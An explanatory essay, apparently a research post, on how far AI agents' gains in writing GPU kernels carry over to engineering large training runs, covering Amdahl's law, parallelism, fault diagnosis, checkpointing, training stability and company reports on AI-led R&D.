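Kernel engineers and training engineers both start with a profiler. A kernel's profile might show that the tensor cores are idle while threads wait for data, so the agent knows to change how the kernel loads its tiles. An engineer on a training run reads a similar timeline for every GPU. When one GPU is slow, the others wait for it, and the profiler usually counts that wait as communication time. The slow GPU hardly waits at all, so an engineer who looked for the GPU with the most communication time would pick a healthy one.

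Reasoning from hardware limits applies to training runs almost as it does to kernels. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on a trillion tokens therefore takes about 4.2 × 10²³ operations. At the H100's peak of 990 TFLOP/s, 1,024 GPUs would finish in 4.8 days. If the run takes 12 days, the GPUs are reaching 40% of their peak, and the engineer has to explain the other 60%. The cause of a kernel's shortfall is usually on the chip, but a run may also lose time to communication that doesn't overlap with computation, slow data loading, restarts, or GPUs waiting for another group of layers to finish.

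Kernel writing and training involve similar memory trade-offs at very different scales. A kernel writer decides how much on-chip storage each tile may use. In a training run, a common set-up needs 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages that the optimizer keeps. For 70 billion parameters, that is 1,120 GB, enough to fill 14 H100s with no room for activations. The engineer can divide this data among more GPUs, which adds communication, or free up space by discarding activations and recomputing them, which adds arithmetic. KernelBench tasks always fit on one GPU, and the score doesn't depend on how much memory a kernel uses.

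Kernel tests also check numerical accuracy, but only for one calculation at a time, while errors in training can accumulate. In BF16, the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so adding an update of 0.001 to a weight of 1 gives 1 again. That error is within KernelBench's 16-bit tolerance of 0.01, so an agent that relied on the grader would get no warning. After 1,000 such updates, the weight should be 2 but is still 1. This is why the optimizer keeps a more precise copy of the weights.

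### From a faster kernel to a faster training step

Even when an agent has these skills, a large speedup on one kernel may do little for the whole run. Amdahl's law gives the overall speedup when one part of a job gets faster and the rest takes as long as before:

$$\text{overall speedup} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

Here $f$ is the part's share of the original time, and $s$ is its speedup. If a kernel takes 20% of a training step and an agent doubles the kernel's speed, the step takes 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 of its original time, an overall speedup of 1.11. The table shows the overall speedup for other values of $f$ and $s$.

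| Kernel's share of the step | Kernel 1.23 times as fast | Kernel twice as fast | Kernel takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 1.04 | 1.11 | 1.25 |
| 60% | 1.13 | 1.43 | 2.50 |

The best public example comes from Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), which describes an agent that proposes programs, scores them automatically and builds on the best ones. The agent found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication in Gemini, Google's main family of language models. This made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

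We can use these two figures to estimate the kernel's share of training time. If 23% faster means a speedup of 1.23, each call takes 81.3% of its former time and saves 18.7%. To save 1% of the whole run, the kernel must have taken 0.01 / 0.187, or about 5.3%, of it. If the 23% is instead the reduction in running time, the share is about 4.3%. Because the 1% is rounded, the share could be anywhere from about 2% to 8%. If it was 5%, even a kernel that took no time would have shortened training by only 5%.

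A saving of 1% is still valuable, since it would free 10,000 chip-days on a run that occupied 10,000 chips for 100 days. Google DeepMind says the agent cut such work from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. Cheap agents can also combine many small gains. If ten kernels each took 5% of a step and all became 1.23 times as fast, the step would run 1.10 times as fast. But the company gives no training result for its larger kernel speedup, of up to 32.5% on FlashAttention.

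### Do the gains survive in a complete model?

A new kernel often works less well in the full program than it did alone, which Amdahl's law doesn't account for. In FastKernels, Oliaro and colleagues found that most of the agents' inference speedups disappeared in complete models.

Amdahl's law predicts part of the loss, since an average over kernels counts a rarely used operation as much as one that dominates the running time. The largest speedups, including 2.2 times on YOLOv10 (object detection) and 1.7 times on OpenFold3 (protein shape prediction), came in models where the rewritten kernels took up most of the running time.

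The other losses came from combining the kernels. FastKernels arranges its tasks in levels, so that a complete layer calls the same small operations that agents have already optimized separately. Oliaro and colleagues took 71 layer-level kernels that were correct and at least as fast as production code when tested alone, and replaced the small operations inside them with the same agent's versions. After the change, 26 (37%) gave wrong results. Some that still worked became slower. One agent's version of the main part of YOLOv10 went from 30.3 times as fast as production code to 7.2 times.

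Running the kernels in full models exposed further faults. Of the failures the researchers could explain, 86% were conflicts with the compiler or crashes on input shapes that the separate tests had never used. Other kernels passed every separate test but ruined the model's output, including one that made an image generator produce only textures.

The ranking of agents also changed. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and KDA, which uses the same Claude model with added steps for planning and review, both wrote correct kernels for 20 of the 21 layers. Claude Code's kernels were faster, with an average speedup of 4.74 compared with 3.05 for KDA's. But after the researchers removed faulty kernels, KDA's remaining ones worked in all 11 test models and Claude Code's in only six. A benchmark that scores kernels one by one would have ranked Claude Code higher, even though its kernels were less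 usable.

Training would probably be a harder test. It adds the backward pass and the weight updates, and a small error can affect every later step. In Weco's experiments with training workloads, most kernels that were faster in isolation didn't make training faster.

### Choosing how to split the model

A kernel task gives the agent fixed matrix sizes. In a large training run, those sizes depend on an earlier decision about how to divide the model and the data among GPUs. There are 66 ways to divide 1,024 GPUs among data, tensor and pipeline parallelism if the degree of each is a power of two, and 38 if tensor parallelism must also stay within an eight-GPU node.

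Each choice affects several costs at once. In a simple pipeline with $p$ groups of layers and a batch cut into $m$ pieces, every GPU is idle for this share of the time:

$$\frac{p-1}{m+p-1}$$

With eight groups and 32 pieces, the idle time is 18%. Using 16 groups halves the number of layers each GPU stores but raises the idle time to 32%. The engineer could cut the batch into more pieces, but smaller pieces make matrix multiplications less efficient, and a larger batch may change how well the model learns. Kernel scores don't measure whether an agent can weigh these trade-offs. Fan and colleagues' tuning agent made such choices on up to 128 GPUs, so some current agents have at least part of this skill.

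As part of the same decision, engineers plan communication by choosing which data crosses the slower network and which computation can run during the transfer to hide the delay. ParallelKernelBench and CommBench test whether a model can write communication code, but the reference program or unfinished source file already specifies what the GPUs need to exchange.

### Finding the machine that failed

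When a kernel fails, the compiler or the grader usually reports it within seconds, and the agent can run the same test again. But if a training run on 1,024 GPUs hangs, 1,023 logs may show the same unfinished collective, and the useful evidence is on the one rank that never joined it, perhaps because its process crashed or is still waiting for a file.

A slow machine is harder to find because it causes no error. One method is to split the machines into two groups, time the same job on each, and repeat with the slower group. With 128 machines, seven rounds isolate a single slow one. But the search interrupts training, and it fails if the fault appears only under full load or after hours of running hot. The engineer then has to decide whether to keep looking or replace several suspect machines and resume training.

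When an agent optimizes a kernel, the bugs it has to fix almost always come from code it has just written. In a training cluster, the cause of a fault may be a colleague's change from last week or a damaged cable. The tests closest to this kind of debugging, such as Anthropic's CoBench, ask agents to diagnose real faults from logs and code.

### Recovering from failures

If a GPU, with its share of the server and network, fails on average once in five years, a ten-hour kernel test has about a 1 in 4,400 chance of hitting a failure. A run on 16,000 such GPUs would hit one about every 2.7 hours. Engineers therefore save the run's state regularly, so that they lose only the work done since the last save.

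They have to decide how often to do this. Suppose each save stops training for $C$ minutes, the run saves every $\tau$ minutes, and a failure occurs every $M$ minutes on average. A failure destroys half an interval of work on average, so the share of time lost is roughly

$$\frac{C}{\tau} + \frac{\tau}{2M}$$

A run loses the least time when the interval between saves is $\tau = \sqrt{2CM}$, where $C$ is the time a save takes and $M$ is the average time between failures. If a save takes half a minute and failures come every 164 minutes, the run should save about every 13 minutes, and it loses 7.8% of its time to saving and redoing lost work. A ten-minute restart after each failure adds another 6%. Cutting the restart to five minutes would recover 3% of the run's time, three times what Google gained from its faster matrix multiplication.

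Recovering a training run after a failure is difficult to engineer. All ranks have to save their state from the same training step, even if one fails while writing. If no spare machine is available, the run may have to continue on fewer GPUs, which means splitting the model and its saved state differently. A kernel benchmark tests none of this, because the grader just starts the program again.

### Judging whether training is stable

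Unlike a kernel task, which has a reference answer for every input, a training run has none, because its purpose is to produce a model that doesn't exist yet. If the loss suddenly jumps at step 40,000, the cause could be a bad batch of data, a learning rate that is too high, an overflow in low-precision arithmetic, or a GPU that returns wrong numbers without reporting an error. The loss may also recover by itself after a few hundred steps.

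The engineer can wait, go back to an earlier checkpoint and skip the suspect data, or lower the learning rate. Each choice can change the final model, and the engineer will rarely learn what the alternatives would have done.

METR notes that concern for training stability makes it harder to select the best of many kernel attempts. An agent can time 300 versions in an afternoon and keep the fastest, but it can't train a model with each version to see which ones make training unstable after a week.

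To separate faults from ordinary variation in inference, Oliaro and colleagues run the unmodified production model twice, measure how much its outputs differ, and judge new kernels against that difference. The same method would work for short training tests. But developers can rarely repeat a full run that takes months, so engineers often have to judge from a single loss curve.

### Deciding with few experiments

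METR's agents made 300 attempts at most of their kernel tasks. If each attempt takes one minute on one GPU, 300 attempts use five GPU-hours. An agent that tested 300 ways of running a training job, each for ten minutes on 1,024 GPUs, would use 51,200 GPU-hours and occupy the cluster for more than two days, so an engineer might get permission for only ten such tests.

An agent with ten attempts has to predict which changes are worth testing and design each test to rule out several explanations at once, whereas an agent with 300 can try many bad ideas and still succeed. Some kernel agents already do a little of this prediction. Hari and colleagues, for example, had agents rank their ideas by the speed-of-light bound before writing code, though a wrong guess on a kernel task wastes about a minute.

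Tests on smaller clusters are cheaper but can give the wrong answer, because latency, slow machines and hardware failures matter more as the cluster grows. The engineer therefore has to know which results from a small test will hold at full scale.

### Will kernel skill transfer to clusters?

Some evidence suggests that agents mainly need feedback from clusters. Speeding up a training step, like speeding up a kernel, involves measuring, forming a hypothesis, changing something and measuring again, so an agent that does this well on one GPU may do it well on many. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. By the time of the report, the rule had been in use for more than a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. Scheduling a fleet of machines is very different from tiling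 a matrix, but in both cases a program can score the proposals automatically.

FastKernels also provides some evidence for transfer. When agents rewrote their layer-level kernels with their own smaller kernels already in place, they produced 80 working kernels instead of 45. Much of the earlier failure therefore came from testing each part alone, and the agents could fix it once the test included the surrounding code. A developer could extend this approach to clusters by stopping processes or slowing GPUs in a small test system, then scoring agents on how quickly they find the fault.

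The opposing view is that scarce feedback and scale make cluster engineering a different job. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes the general constraint on AI research. Researchers without computing power can't find out which of their ideas work, and computing power is useless without ideas to test. Tadepalli represents this with a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization:

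$$\text{progress} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{compute}^{0.45}$$

In this model, doubling labour without adding computing power makes progress only 1.46 times as fast, and ten times the labour makes it about 3.5 times as fast. The exponents are assumptions, and the model describes AI research as a whole. But the same limit would apply to agents sharing one cluster, since they could propose changes much faster than they could test them.

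The two sides would agree about an agent with unlimited access to a cluster and a reliable score, but they disagree about how much of the job developers can turn into that kind of practice. Developers can already do this for the speed of a training step, because a few minutes of training give a usable measurement. Fan and colleagues' results show agents making real gains there. Developers could also insert faults to give agents practice with hangs and restarts, although an inserted fault may be easier to find than a new one.

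Judging whether a training run is stable is the skill least likely to transfer from kernel tasks. Signs of instability appear slowly, and a run's speed doesn't show whether the model is still learning properly. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 fits this pattern. The model was strongest on tasks with a continuous score and below expert level on tasks that needed more judgment. Kernel results are therefore better evidence of how well an agent can tune a working training run than of how well it can fix a failing one.

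### What companies report about their own engineering

AI companies have evidence that no public benchmark provides, because their agents already work on real training systems. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed regularly publishing figures on how much AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from almost none in February.

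In *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, Huamani (2026) explains that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. For about 90% of the work, Claude at least did large parts under close human direction. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic.

This is strong evidence that agents do much more than write isolated kernels. Anthropic's work includes keeping training runs going, and a company that competes on speed has little reason to give agents a quarter of its research work if the results are poor. But the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and the 26% covers all kinds of research and development. It doesn't show how much of the work involved large clusters, or whether Claude led the diagnosis of failed runs or only wrote scripts to collect logs.

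The 26% share of the work also doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If that share had once taken 26% of the staff's time and now took none, Amdahl's law would limit the resulting speedup to 1.35 times. Faster work on the other 74% could increase the speedup, while time spent checking Claude's output would reduce it.

Some of the work may also be new. In an earlier staff survey, Anthropic found that 27% of Claude-assisted work was tasks nobody would otherwise have done, including convenient extras such as interactive dashboards. These tasks increase Claude's share without saving anyone time. Most employees said at the time that they could fully delegate at most 20% of their work, but that figure is probably out of date because so much has changed since February.

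The best outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR's staff spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

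This is useful evidence about the total effect, but it provides little information about systems engineering in particular, because the measured improvement is in the models' scores, which also depend on data, training methods and computing power. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have expanded its research computing to keep up with more productive staff, and that accounting for this lowers AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. Readers can't easily settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

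Researchers also disagree about how much staff productivity speeds up overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling the pace of progress through higher productivity would take roughly ten times the gain Anthropic had observed. Redwood Research takes that to mean labour about 40 times as fast, but guesses that about five times as fast would be enough. Because these estimates differ so much, a productivity figure alone can't establish how much faster a company trains its models.

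Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, agrees about the benchmarks but warns that evidence from companies depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases. For training systems, the most useful release would give separate figures for work on kernels, parallelism, hardware faults and unstable runs, and would include cases where a person had to take over.
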